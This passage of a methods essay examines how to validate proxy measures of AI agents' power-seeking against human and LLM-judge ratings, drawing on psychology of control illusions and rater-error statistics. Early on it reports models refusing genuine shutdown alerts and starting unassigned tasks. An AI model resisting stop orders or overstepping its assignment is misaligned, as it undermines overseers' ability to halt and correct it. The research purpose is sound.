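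Intent is especially unclear for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It could see the names of later tasks and sometimes began them without instructions, inventing the requirements. This exceeds the assigned task, but Azarm and colleagues attribute some of this behavior to hallucination. A rater might count such a case when judging whether the model took more than it needed, but not when judging whether it meant to gain power.

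Length may affect the ratings too. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Models may misbehave more on hard tasks, but a longer record also contains more commands that could trigger a flag.

#### What the low rate leaves out

The rate also depends on what Azarm and colleagues told the judge to ignore. The judge flagged too much at first, so they revised its instructions. The final version did not flag unnecessary use of administrator rights if this was standard practice. Someone interested in the options an agent gains would want to count those cases.

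Refusals to stop are another borderline case. During some tasks, the models received a security alert telling them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Both argued that the alert might not be genuine, although it contained the correct code. Azarm and colleagues define power-seeking to include resisting termination, but they scored these refusals separately as resistance to goal modification. Counting them as power-seeking would have made the headline rate much higher.

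### How people misjudge control

Raters who understand what they are being asked to rate may still misjudge it. Psychologists have studied this mainly by asking people how much control they have over their surroundings, in experiments where the experimenter knows how much they really have.

In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion of control as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds justify. In one of her studies, people either chose a lottery ticket or received one from the experimenter. According to *The Deployment of Personal Luck*, those who chose their ticket asked nearly 4.5 times as much to sell it as those who were given one. In another study, which Clark and Wohl (2021) describe, Langer offered to swap people's tickets for tickets in a lottery with obviously better odds. Among people who had been involved with their ticket over several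 days, 64% kept it, compared with 32% of those who had dealt with it all at once.

As Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) explain, people's reluctance to give up a ticket they chose became influential evidence that choice makes people feel more likely to win. This evidence is indirect because people might also keep a ticket because they would regret seeing it win for someone else. The study of involvement offers better evidence because the more involved group also reported more confidence that their ticket would win.

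A similar illusion could affect ratings of the control page with random exits. If an agent compares the four buttons at length and presses B, and the shop then moves to B by chance, a rater could easily conclude that the agent controlled the outcome.

To measure control, one has to compare what happens after an action with what happens otherwise:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{another action})$$

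With random exits, B follows 25% of the time whichever button the agent presses, so $\Delta P$ is zero. With unreliable exits, $\Delta P$ is $0.7 - 0.1 = 0.6$.

People seem to pay too much attention to success and too little to this comparison. In Cobbs's dissertation, people judged how much control they had over a light. They overestimated their control when it was low and underestimated it when it was high, and their estimates seemed to follow how often they succeeded.

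#### Success and reported control

*The Influence of Decoding Accuracy on Perceived Control* (Fard and Grosse-Wentrup, 2014) tested this with 20 people using a simulated brain–computer interface, a device that turns brain signals into commands. The participants used ordinary keys to move a ball left or right towards a target at least 11 steps away. Each key press moved the ball in the chosen direction with a probability between 50% (no control) and 100%. A trial ended when the ball reached the target or after two minutes. Participants then said whether their actions had at least some influence.

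Participants said yes in about 18% of trials in which they had no control. The share of yes answers passed one half at 65% obedience and barely rose once obedience exceeded 75%. This levelling off is reasonable for a question about "some" influence, but it makes the answers a poor measure of how much control a person has. At 75% obedience, a key press carries only 0.19 bits of information about the ball's next step, compared with 1 bit at 100%.

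People who reached the target often reported control even when they had little, while people who ran out of time rarely did, even when the ball obeyed 80% of their key presses on average. This is partly reasonable, because failure is evidence of weak control. If each step took four seconds, a trial allowed 30 steps, so someone who failed had seen the ball obey at most 20 times. But even 20 out of 30 suggests some influence, so the participants who denied having any were probably relying too heavily on the outcome.

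#### Shared goals and reported control

People can also misjudge their power when an outcome matches their intention but has a different cause. In *Virtual Co-Embodiment* (Fribourg, Ogawa and colleagues, 2019), 24 men worked in pairs in virtual reality. Each pair shared one virtual body, whose hand followed a weighted average of their two hands. One man's share of control was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and his partner had the rest. After touching one of four spheres with the virtual hand, both rated their feeling of control from 1 to 7.

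The ratings followed actual control closely. In every task, they rose steadily with the share of control. But they were too high at the bottom of the scale when both men had the same goal. The table gives the values of the fitted straight lines at each end:

| Task | Rating at 0% control | Rating at 100% control |
|---|---|---|
| Each chooses a sphere freely | 1.77 | 6.64 |
| Both aim for the same sphere | 2.94 | 6.73 |
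| Both follow the same path to the same sphere | 2.49 | 6.93 |

A man with no control who aimed for the same sphere as his partner saw the virtual hand do roughly what he intended. His average rating was 2.94, about a third of the way up the scale, although the correct answer was 1.

Fribourg and colleagues explain this with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's theory that people feel they caused an event if they had an intention beforehand, the event matches it and no other cause seems likely. Transcripts of AI agents can easily meet all three conditions. For example, the agent may write that it will log in as administrator, and the next page may show the control panel. A rater would credit the agent with the login even if the website had logged it in automatically, as the shop administration site in WebArena normally does.

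#### Whether some raters judge control better

Choosing different raters may not solve the problem. Experiments reported by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson in 1979 suggested that depressed people judge their control more accurately than other people do. Cobbs did not find this in people with clinical depression, and *Depressive realism and clinical depression* found that depressed patients were no more likely to reason correctly about control. They sometimes came closer to the right answer, but only because they applied the wrong rule to less accurate information. Bownds (2022), in *Sadder but Wiser?*, describes a later replication that also did not find the effect. A critic quoted in Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?* objected that the replication repeated only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the least robust findings.

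These experiments asked people about their own control. Someone rating an AI agent might do better because they have no stake in the result, but they also have less information. Participants in the ball game could press the other key and see what happened, while a transcript shows only what followed the action the agent took. Raters often see the outcome too, as in Ning and colleagues' annotation tool, which showed the screen immediately after each action.

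To measure how much the outcome affects ratings, researchers could show two groups the same login and the same description of what the account can do, but have the agent complete its task in one version and fail in the other. The login gives the agent the same options in both versions, so if the group that sees the agent succeed rates those options higher, the difference is an error.

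## Testing whether proxy scores and human ratings converge

If a proxy's scores for an agent's actions correlate with people's ratings of power, both may be measuring power or something else, such as how skilfully the agent worked. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher also has to measure the alternatives.

### The multitrait–multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske proposed a design for this problem in psychology in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). The researcher measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlates every measure with every other. The design is needed because a score reflects the method as well as the trait. In one early study, ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, far more than the two qualities plausibly do. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which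 a rater's general impression of someone affects every rating.

For an AI agent, the traits could be power gained, task progress and harmfulness, measured for each of a few hundred actions. The methods could be computation, human ratings and a language model judge. Computation would measure each trait differently, using the power proxy for power gained, the share of automatic task checks that pass for task progress, and the number of customer records damaged or exposed for harmfulness.

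The table gives invented correlations for a case that supports the proxy. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between two methods of measuring the same trait are in bold.

| Measure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power, computed (the proxy) | (0.60) | | | | | | | | |
| 2. Progress, computed | 0.18 | (0.90) | | | | | | | |
| 3. Harm, computed | 0.17 | 0.00 | (0.85) | | | | | | |
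| 4. Power, people | **0.56** | 0.20 | 0.19 | (0.80) | | | | | |
| 5. Progress, people | 0.17 | **0.68** | 0.00 | 0.35 | (0.80) | | | | |
| 6. Harm, people | 0.17 | 0.00 | **0.64** | 0.35 | 0.16 | (0.80) | | | |
| 7. Power, judge | **0.42** | 0.15 | 0.14 | **0.62** | 0.28 | 0.28 | (0.85) | | |
| 8. Progress, judge | 0.13 | **0.51** | 0.00 | 0.28 | **0.62** | 0.14 | 0.60 | (0.85) | |
| 9. Harm, judge | 0.13 | 0.00 | **0.48** | 0.28 | 0.14 | **0.62** | 0.60 | 0.49 | (0.85) |

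Campbell and Fiske look for four things:

- The bold correlations should be well above zero. The proxy correlates at 0.56 with people's ratings of power.
- Each should exceed the correlations that the same two measures have with a different trait measured by a different method. The proxy correlates at only 0.17 with people's ratings of progress and harm.
- Each should also exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. People's ratings of power correlate at 0.35 with their ratings of progress and of harm, which is below 0.56.
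- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Here, power is always more closely related to progress and harm than those two are to each other.

The proxy and the human ratings pass, but the judge's scores show a strong halo effect. Its power scores correlate at 0.60 with its own progress scores and at only 0.42 with the proxy. Campbell and Fiske found patterns this bad or worse in most of the published data they examined. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, peer ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but each correlated with a word-association test of the same trait at only 0.10 to 0.16.

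The judge's agreement with people is also weaker evidence than its agreement with the proxy, because people and the judge read the same transcripts. The table shows the effect of this, since people's progress ratings correlate at 0.14 with the judge's harm ratings even though computed progress and computed harm are unrelated. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which includes a multitrait–multimethod matrix for language models, treats human ratings as the main criterion for a similar reason, which is that language-model judges may share biases with the models they judge.

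Now suppose that another proxy mostly tracks skill. Only its own correlations change, and the rest of the matrix stays the same. These numbers are invented too:

| The proxy's correlation with | Supports the proxy | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Power, people | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Power, judge | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Progress, computed | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Progress, people | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Progress, judge | 0.13 | 0.43 |
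| Harm, computed | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Harm, people | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Harm, judge | 0.13 | 0.04 |

The progress rows show that the proxy mainly measures something other than power. A researcher who measured only power could miss this and report that the proxy converges with human judgment, because with 200 actions, a correlation of 0.32 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand studies. Psychologists rejected a test of "social intelligence" on similar grounds. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48.

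This second pattern is a real possibility for effective empowerment, which Song and colleagues propose as a proxy for capability.

Passing this test shows only that a proxy is distinct from the other traits in the matrix. The proxy might still track how active the agent is, for example, so the researcher could add the number of different pages the agent opened as a fourth trait.

### How unreliable measures limit agreement

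Random error lowers every correlation in the matrix. If the errors are independent, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by $\sqrt{r_X\, r_Y}$, where the reliabilities $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the shares of each measure's variance that do not come from error. With reliabilities of 0.6 for the proxy and 0.8 for the human ratings, a perfect true correlation would appear as $\sqrt{0.48}$, or about 0.69. The observed 0.56 in the supporting matrix is therefore 81% of the highest value one could expect.

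The formula also helps in deciding whether to spend money on more raters or more proxy estimates. Averaging $k$ equally good raters raises reliability from $r$ to $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$. If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, four have 0.8 and eight have 0.89. Going from four raters to eight would raise the ceiling only from 0.69 to 0.73, because the proxy is already the noisier measure. Keeping four raters and averaging three independent proxy estimates would raise it to 0.81.

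Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation, but this correction can mislead in several ways.

The proxy scores and human ratings may share errors. Suppose their true correlation is 0.5, but the word "password" raises both, so that their errors correlate at 0.6. The observed correlation is then about 0.52, and the correction raises it to 0.75.

A reliability coefficient may measure consistency across the wrong kind of repetition. An estimator's scores might correlate at 0.95 when a researcher retrains it on the same recordings, but at only 0.6 when each estimate comes from new recordings. Using 0.95 would correct for too little error, because it leaves out the variation between sets of recordings.

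Some reliability statistics reveal little about the measuring instrument. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short answers against ten-item checklists. A common measure of consistency among the ten verdicts was 0.522 for the judge and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Using 0.52 as the reliability when correcting for measurement error would raise a correlation of 0.60 to 0.83, even if the verdicts contained no errors.

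Zhu therefore objects to the conclusion in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) that low reliability is a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Low reliability may only mean that the items were too similar. The paper's advice to check a judge's consistency before comparing it with people is still sensible.

Reliability also depends on which actions are rated, so it is risky to borrow a reliability from another study. If true scores have a variance of 4 and errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 0.8. If the actions differ less in power, so that true scores have a variance of only 1, the same raters have a reliability of 0.5. Researchers should therefore estimate reliabilities and correlations from the same actions.

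The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 200 actions, an observed correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.65. After correction, the interval is about 0.66 to 0.94, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. In *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend measuring each combination of trait and method in several ways, estimating the error-free correlations with a statistical model, and formally testing whether they meet Campbell and Fiske's criteria. They demonstrate this on data from 18,047 people, but a study of power is likely to include far fewer actions.

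A safety team should also look at the uncorrected correlation. Its monitor has to use the noisy scores, so a high correlation between error-free versions of the measures is weak evidence that the monitor will work well.

### A direct three-way test

The matrix shows whether measures agree with each other, but not whether they match power under an exact definition. To find out, a researcher could run an agent in a small version of the shop with fully known rules. Each action would get three scores: the exact change in power, the proxy's estimate of that change, and blind human ratings.

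The researcher calculates the exact score by subtracting power before the action from power after it, using one stated definition of power. The proxy's score should also be a difference between states. EELMA's scores for single actions would be unsuitable because they favour rare actions.

#### Choosing the actions

Most clicks in ordinary runs barely change the agent's power, so a random sample would contain few informative cases. The researcher could instead draw 40 actions from each of five bands of exact change in power: losses, no change, and small, medium and large gains. Selecting only actions with high proxy scores would exclude every gain that the proxy misses.

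The sample should also separate power from task progress and harm. It should include logins that don't advance the task, progress that brings no new access, and harmful actions that leave the agent with less power, such as deleting its own account.

Sampling evenly across the bands spreads the scores more widely than in ordinary runs, which raises the correlations. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* notes the same problem with its human ratings, which cover a deliberately varied subset of responses. To estimate agreement in ordinary runs, the researcher can weight each action by how often actions in its band occur in those runs.

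#### Asking the raters

Raters who compare two actions don't have to decide what a "5 out of 7" means. For each pair, one group could answer "In which case did the agent gain more ability to bring about different outcomes in the shop?" and a separate group could answer "In which case did the agent gain more power?" Comparing the two groups' answers would show how closely the formal definition of power matches the everyday meaning of the word.

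Raters should be able to answer "about equal" or "cannot tell". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forcing raters to choose one answer when several seem reasonable can distort the results. In their study of toxic comments, the usual validation method selected an LLM judge that performed 34% worse than the judge they selected after allowing for multiple reasonable answers. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

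If each of the 200 actions appears in ten pairs, there are 1,000 pairs, and four raters per pair give 4,000 answers to each question. The Bradley–Terry model turns these into a score $s_i$ for each action by assuming that the probability of choosing action $i$ over action $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

An action whose score is 1 point higher would then win about 73% of the time.

Other raters should answer the questions about progress and harm. In data that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, ratings of people's popularity and expansiveness correlated at 0.84 when observers rated both traits as part of one task, and at 0.47 when group members assessed them in separate tasks.

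#### Controlling what raters see

Raters need to see the state before and after each action, and a plain summary of what each account and tool can do. A short quiz can check that they have understood it. They should not see the proxy's score or the agent's reasoning, since the reasoning could lead them to judge intent instead of power.

A study of trainee psychologists shows why blinding matters. Staff rated the trainees after seeing the trainees' self-ratings and their teammates' ratings. For assertiveness, staff and teammate ratings correlated at 0.71, while teammate and self-ratings, which were made independently, correlated at 0.46. Campbell and Fiske give other possible reasons for the closer agreement, including that staff and teammates both saw the trainees from outside. Blinding the staff to the earlier ratings might therefore not have removed the whole difference.

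Raters should not learn whether the agent completed its task, except in a separate test of how much the outcome affects their answers. Another test should check whether wording affects ratings. One version might describe an action as "logs in as administrator" and another as "switches to account 7", with the same list of permissions beside both. The exact change in power is identical, so any average difference in ratings is an error. The proxy and the language model judge should also receive both versions.

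#### Reading the three correlations

A proxy and a set of ratings can each match the exact values well and still agree poorly with each other. If their correlations with the exact values are $a$ and $b$, their correlation with each other can be anywhere in the range

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If the proxy scores and the human ratings each have a correlation of 0.8 with the exact values, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. It would be 0.64 if they differ from the exact values in unrelated ways. A correlation of 0.85 would mean that they share something that the exact values leave out. This could be a bias, such as a response to the word "administrator", or a part of power that the definition misses.

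### What existing studies have compared

A limited search of preprints found no study that makes this three-way comparison or correlates a formal measure of power with human ratings, though one may exist. Song and colleagues come closest. They compare EELMA with counted values and with a language model's scores, but they collected no human ratings.

Other researchers have compared empowerment with people's experiences or behaviour. In *Predicting Player Experience without the Player* (2017), Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues had AI players run through levels of a video game and averaged the empowerment of the states they visited. People then played levels with different averages while thinking aloud, and their comments revealed different kinds of experience. The analysis was qualitative, so it gives no correlation. Guckelsberger and colleagues also cite Trendafilov and Murray-Smith's *Information-theoretic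 characterization of uncertainty in manual control* as linking low-empowerment interfaces to frustration. But frustration isn't a rating of power, and a difficult interface could cause it in other ways.

*Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (2020) reports that agents' empowerment correlated with how closely they behaved like people, with coefficients from 0.44 to 0.93 depending on the environment. Human-like agents therefore often had high empowerment, but this doesn't show that anyone would call them powerful.

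In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025), children and adults chose between two machines, one for controlling an object's size and one for controlling its colour. When the task was to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the size machine. People evidently notice what they can control, but picking the right tool for a stated goal doesn't require a general idea of power.

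The evidence on whether people and language model judges agree is better. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, had three students and two language models rate how strongly responses expressed each of ten values, including power. Correlations between raters ranged from 0.735 to 0.804, and GPT-4o agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another. However, "power" here meant valuing status and dominance, and a model can endorse dominance without gaining any access.

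### Should human ratings count as a criterion?

One can object that human ratings don't belong in the three-way test. We don't check an entropy calculation by asking people how uncertain a coin toss seems. If a proxy is meant to estimate empowerment, we can only judge its accuracy by comparing it with empowerment itself, and people are known to misjudge control. Song and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method can flag influential behaviour without human labels.

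Measures of power can also be compared without a survey. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares them against four requirements: a measure should not depend on assumptions about which rewards are likely, should count steering but not luck, should have a meaningful zero and maximum, and should show how much power a person has lost. The paper rejects average optimal value, partly because a state can score highly through luck. For example, a page whose only button leads to an outcome always worth 0.9 scores higher than a page offering a free choice among four outcomes with rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of which averages 0.8. The paper also rejects empowerment as a measure of lost power, because empowerment is unrelated to what people want to attain.

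But requiring a measure to count steering and not luck is itself a judgment about what power means. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also relies on intuition in its objections to empowerment, as do Heitzig and Potham in preferring reliability. So human judgment is already a criterion, but it comes from a few researchers who know which definition they are defending.

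How much human ratings matter depends on the claim. A paper that reports a rise of 0.3 bits in effective empowerment needs evidence that the estimate is accurate, which ratings can't provide. But if a paper tells regulators that an agent "gained power", it relies on the ordinary meaning of "power". If well-informed people consistently deny that the agent gained power, either the paper's definition is wrong for that purpose or the paper should use another word.

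Human ratings are most useful as a criterion in cases simple enough for people to understand fully. Researchers could ask people whether two buttons that always work give more power than four that sometimes fail, and vary how often the four work. People whose answers follow average optimal value would switch to the four buttons once those work more than 67% of the time, and people whose answers follow empowerment would switch at about 81%. A consistent switching point would favour one definition over the other. If it moved whenever the question was reworded, the ordinary meaning of "power" would be too vague to decide between the definitions, and researchers would have to choose based on what the measure is for.

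## Telling proxy failure from annotator error

When a proxy and human raters rank two actions in opposite orders, either one side is wrong or the proxy measures something different from what the raters judged. In a small environment, an exact value gives a third ranking, which helps narrow down the cause.

### Patterns of disagreement

If there are no ties, any disagreement among the three orderings means that two agree and one differs. The table gives examples from the five versions of the shop's control page, with invented rater answers.

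| Who differs | Example | First suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Outcome entropy ranks random exits above two exits. Empowerment and raters rank two exits higher. | Proxy failure |
| Raters | Raters who saw one lucky press rank random exits above two exits. Empowerment and an accurate estimate of it rank two exits higher. | Annotator error |
| Raters | Raters rank unreliable exits above two exits. Empowerment and an accurate estimate of it rank two exits higher. | Definition mismatch |
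| Exact value | Average optimal value ranks unreliable exits above two exits. Raters and an estimate of empowerment rank two exits higher. | The chosen definition |
| Exact value | As above, but the calculation assumes that the buttons work 70% of the time, and they really work 60% of the time. | The model of the environment |
| Exact value | Empowerment ranks two exits above random exits. Outcome entropy and raters who saw many different outcomes rank random exits higher. | A confound that misleads both |

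The majority can be wrong, as in the last row, where the proxy and the raters agree because both count variety as control. In the row with the faulty model, the correct average optimal value of the unreliable page is 0.64, below the 0.667 for two exits, so correcting the model removes the disagreement.

A proxy can be accurate even if it disagrees with both the exact value and the raters. If the exact value is the average optimal value, and both it and the raters give unreliable exits more weight than empowerment does, a perfect estimator of empowerment would disagree with both.

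### Follow-up tests

Each suspicion can be tested by changing one thing and measuring again. The table shows what to conclude depending on whether the new measurement reverses the order.

| Test | If the order reverses | If the order stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Show raters everything each button can do | Raters had misjudged the consequences | Missing information does not explain their answer |
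| Repeat the rating blind, in a new sequence | The ratings are unreliable | The cause is systematic |
| Ask about "ability to bring about different outcomes" instead of "power" | Raters had answered a different question | The word "power" does not explain their answer |
| Replace varied but useless outcomes with identical ones | The proxy or the raters had responded to variety | Variety does not explain the order |
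| Retrain the proxy with new random seeds | The proxy is too noisy for this pair | The proxy may still be biased |
| Recompute the exact value for other goals | The exact order depends on the choice of goals | Those goals do not explain the disagreement |

The researcher should write down these interpretations before running the tests, because an unwelcome result is too easy to explain away afterwards. For example, if raters still prefer random exits after seeing all the probabilities, a defender of the proxy could call them stubborn, even though the same person would have accepted a change of mind as proof of annotator error.

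Some raters will change their answers even if the new information has no effect. Suppose a rater is right 80% of the time and errs only through random lapses. If we ask again about just the pairs the rater got wrong, the new answers will be right 80% of the time. A second group should therefore repeat the rating without the new information, and only the difference between the groups should count as the information's effect.

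Rewording the question tests whether ambiguity causes the disagreement between annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) predicts that if it does, clearer instructions should increase agreement. It also predicts that language models will disagree more on the texts that divide people. A researcher could look for the same pattern in pairs of actions before paying for a second round of ratings.

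One can test for the confound in the last row of the first table by making the four outcomes of the random-exits page identical. The agent still has no control, so empowerment stays at zero and the average optimal value stays at 0.5, but outcome entropy falls from 2 bits to zero. If the raters' scores also fall, the raters had been responding partly to variety.

Retraining a power estimator with new seeds is a weaker test than it seems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) trained two language model judges that differed only in random seed. The judges' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between judges built on different models. A power estimator could likewise repeat a mistake in every run, so new recordings or a different encoder would be a stronger test.

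Recomputing the exact value can show that nobody made a mistake. Unreliable exits are better than two exits for goals that few outcomes satisfy, but worse for goals that most outcomes satisfy. Raters who imagine an easily satisfied agent could therefore disagree with an exact value computed for a demanding one.

### When raters outvote the proxy

On a real website there is no exact value, and one has to weigh the raters against the proxy. Suppose the proxy orders 90% of pairs correctly, five raters are each right 80% of the time, and all their errors are independent. If all five oppose the proxy, there are two possibilities:

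- The proxy is wrong and all the raters are right, which has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.8^5 = 0.0328$.
- The proxy is right and all the raters are wrong, which has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.2^5 = 0.000288$.

Dividing one by the other gives odds of about 114 to 1 against the proxy. In general, if the proxy is right with probability $p$, each rater is right with probability $q$, and $m$ raters oppose the proxy while $k$ support it, the odds against it are

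$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{m-k}$$

When the annotators split 3–2 against the proxy, the odds that the majority is right are 4 to 9, so the proxy is still more likely to be right.

Now suppose that all five raters share an illusion on 10% of pairs and get every one of those pairs wrong. On the other 90%, their errors are independent as before. The probability that the proxy is right and all the raters are wrong rises to

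$$0.9 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2^5) = 0.0903$$

while the probability that the proxy is wrong and all the raters are right falls to $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.8^5 = 0.0295$. The odds against the proxy are now only about 1 to 3.

| Raters against and for the proxy | Odds against the proxy, independent errors | Odds against the proxy, shared illusion on 10% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 114 to 1 | 1 to 3 |
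| 4–1 | 7 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 3–2 | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 |

In this example, a 4–1 vote is stronger evidence against the proxy than a unanimous one. The illusion would have misled everyone, so a single dissenter rules it out. Adding raters makes unanimity even less convincing. If ten raters all oppose the proxy, the odds that it is wrong are only about 1 to 9, since ten people who are each right 80% of the time would rarely all agree without an illusion. Real illusions seldom affect everyone, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a majority vote still can't settle a systematic disagreement.

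When five raters unanimously disagree with the proxy, the proxy is still more likely to be right if a shared illusion misleads all five on more than about 3.5% of pairs. Researchers can estimate this rate by including pairs whose order is known, such as a full site and a copy with one link disabled. If the raters make no unanimous errors on 85 such pairs, a rate above 3.5% is unlikely at the usual 95% confidence level. The known pairs need to include the same features that could mislead raters in the disputed pairs, such as lucky successes and words like "administrator".

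#### Shared errors among language model judges

Language model judges are cheap enough for researchers to measure how often they err together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items in the main test, and 90.9% of these unanimous answers were right. If the judges had been equally accurate but independent, 99.99% of their unanimous answers would have been right. "Right" here means matching the majority of 100 people, so an illusion shared by most of them would count as right.

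A standard formula expresses such dependence as an effective number of judges. If $n$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges by giving each of five smaller models two different prompts, and found that the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. They also tested three leading models from different companies, which chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time. Despite this accuracy, the three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

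In the shared-illusion example, the five raters' errors correlate at 0.29, which makes them equivalent to about 2.3 independent raters. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number describes how much averaging reduces random variation and doesn't predict how often the majority is right. Using 2.3 raters in the odds formula would put the odds against the proxy at about even, when the correct odds are 1 to 3.

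The same problem affects significance tests. If five raters each judge 200 pairs, a test that treats their 1,000 votes as independent exaggerates the evidence. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, such a test found a significant difference between two sets of responses, while a test that counted each item once did not.

### Estimating rater error without a reference

A majority vote gives every rater the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Their application was medical records. The usual procedure is:

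1. Take the majority answer as a first guess for each item.
2. Estimate how common each answer is and how often each rater confuses one answer with another.
3. Use these rates to recompute the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If $\pi_z$ is how common the true answer $z$ is, and $\theta_j(y_j \mid z)$ is the probability that rater $j$ answers $y_j$ when the truth is $z$, step 3 uses

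$$P(z \mid y) \propto \pi_z \prod_j \theta_j(y_j \mid z)$$

The result can differ from the majority vote. The following example takes its numbers from *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014), which used them for a generic two-answer task. Suppose 20% of actions increase an agent's power. Two raters say that a particular action did, and a third says it didn't.

| Rater | Answer | Says "yes" when power increased | Says "yes" when it did not |
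|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 75% | 40% |
| 2 | Yes | 65% | 30% |
| 3 | No | 90% | 20% |

The score for an increase is $0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975$, and the score for no increase is $0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.0768$. Dividing the first score by the sum of the two gives an 11% probability of an increase. The two "yes" answers are weak evidence because these raters often raise false alarms. The third rater's "no" is stronger evidence because that rater rarely misses an increase.

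#### How agreement reveals accuracy

It may seem impossible to learn who is right without an answer key, but independent errors leave a trace in the rates of agreement. Suppose raters choose the more powerful of two actions shown in random order, and rater $i$ is right with probability $q_i$. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. If $A_{ij}$ is how often raters $i$ and $j$ agree, then

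$$2A_{ij} - 1 = (2q_i-1)(2q_j-1)$$

Three raters give three such equations, which is enough to find all three accuracies:

$$(2q_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2A_{12}-1)(2A_{13}-1)}{2A_{23}-1}$$

The proxy can serve as one of the three raters. If it agrees with each of two people on 74% of pairs and they agree with each other on 68%, the formula gives an accuracy of 90% for the proxy and 80% for each person. This assumes that all three do better than chance, because accuracies of 10% for the proxy and 20% for each person would produce the same agreement rates.

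A shared illusion breaks the method. Suppose both people are wrong on the same 10% of pairs and otherwise have independent errors, as before. They now agree with each other on 71.2% of pairs and with the proxy on only 67.6%. The formula then reverses the order of their accuracies:

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 90% | 77% |
| Each person | 72% | 83% |

The method treats shared errors as evidence that both annotators know the answer. Passonneau and Carpenter observed such errors when annotators marked names in a collection of texts. Several annotators missed the same hard names, which made them look more accurate than they were.

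More elaborate models relax the assumption of independence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) describes one that directly represents dependence between judges, such as that caused by a shared prompt. This can help if some judges share an error and others don't. But if every judge makes the same mistake on the same items, their answers alone are not enough to distinguish the mistake from the truth. In Kohli's experiments, Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, even with access to the right answers.

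Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate accuracy and find shared mistakes. For power, these examples could be pairs of pages with a known order. A researcher could then measure the raters' accuracy instead of inferring it from their agreement.

### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

All these models assume that each item has one right answer. But if an item asks whether a page with two exits gives more power than a page with unreliable exits, there may not be one, since the answer depends on how much unreliability matters.

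Guerdan and colleagues separate three causes of variation in human ratings. Raters may interpret the question differently, they may have a lapse of attention, or they may find several answers reasonable and have to pick one. In their model, a list $\theta$ gives the share of raters who hold each set of reasonable answers. A matrix $E$ describes how lapses change these sets, and a matrix $F$ describes how people pick one answer from a set. The share of raters who give each answer is

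$$O = F E\,\theta$$

Very different opinions can therefore produce the same votes. If raters split evenly between the two pages, at least three explanations are possible:

| What raters think | If they answer again later | If they may mark every reasonable answer |
|---|---|---|
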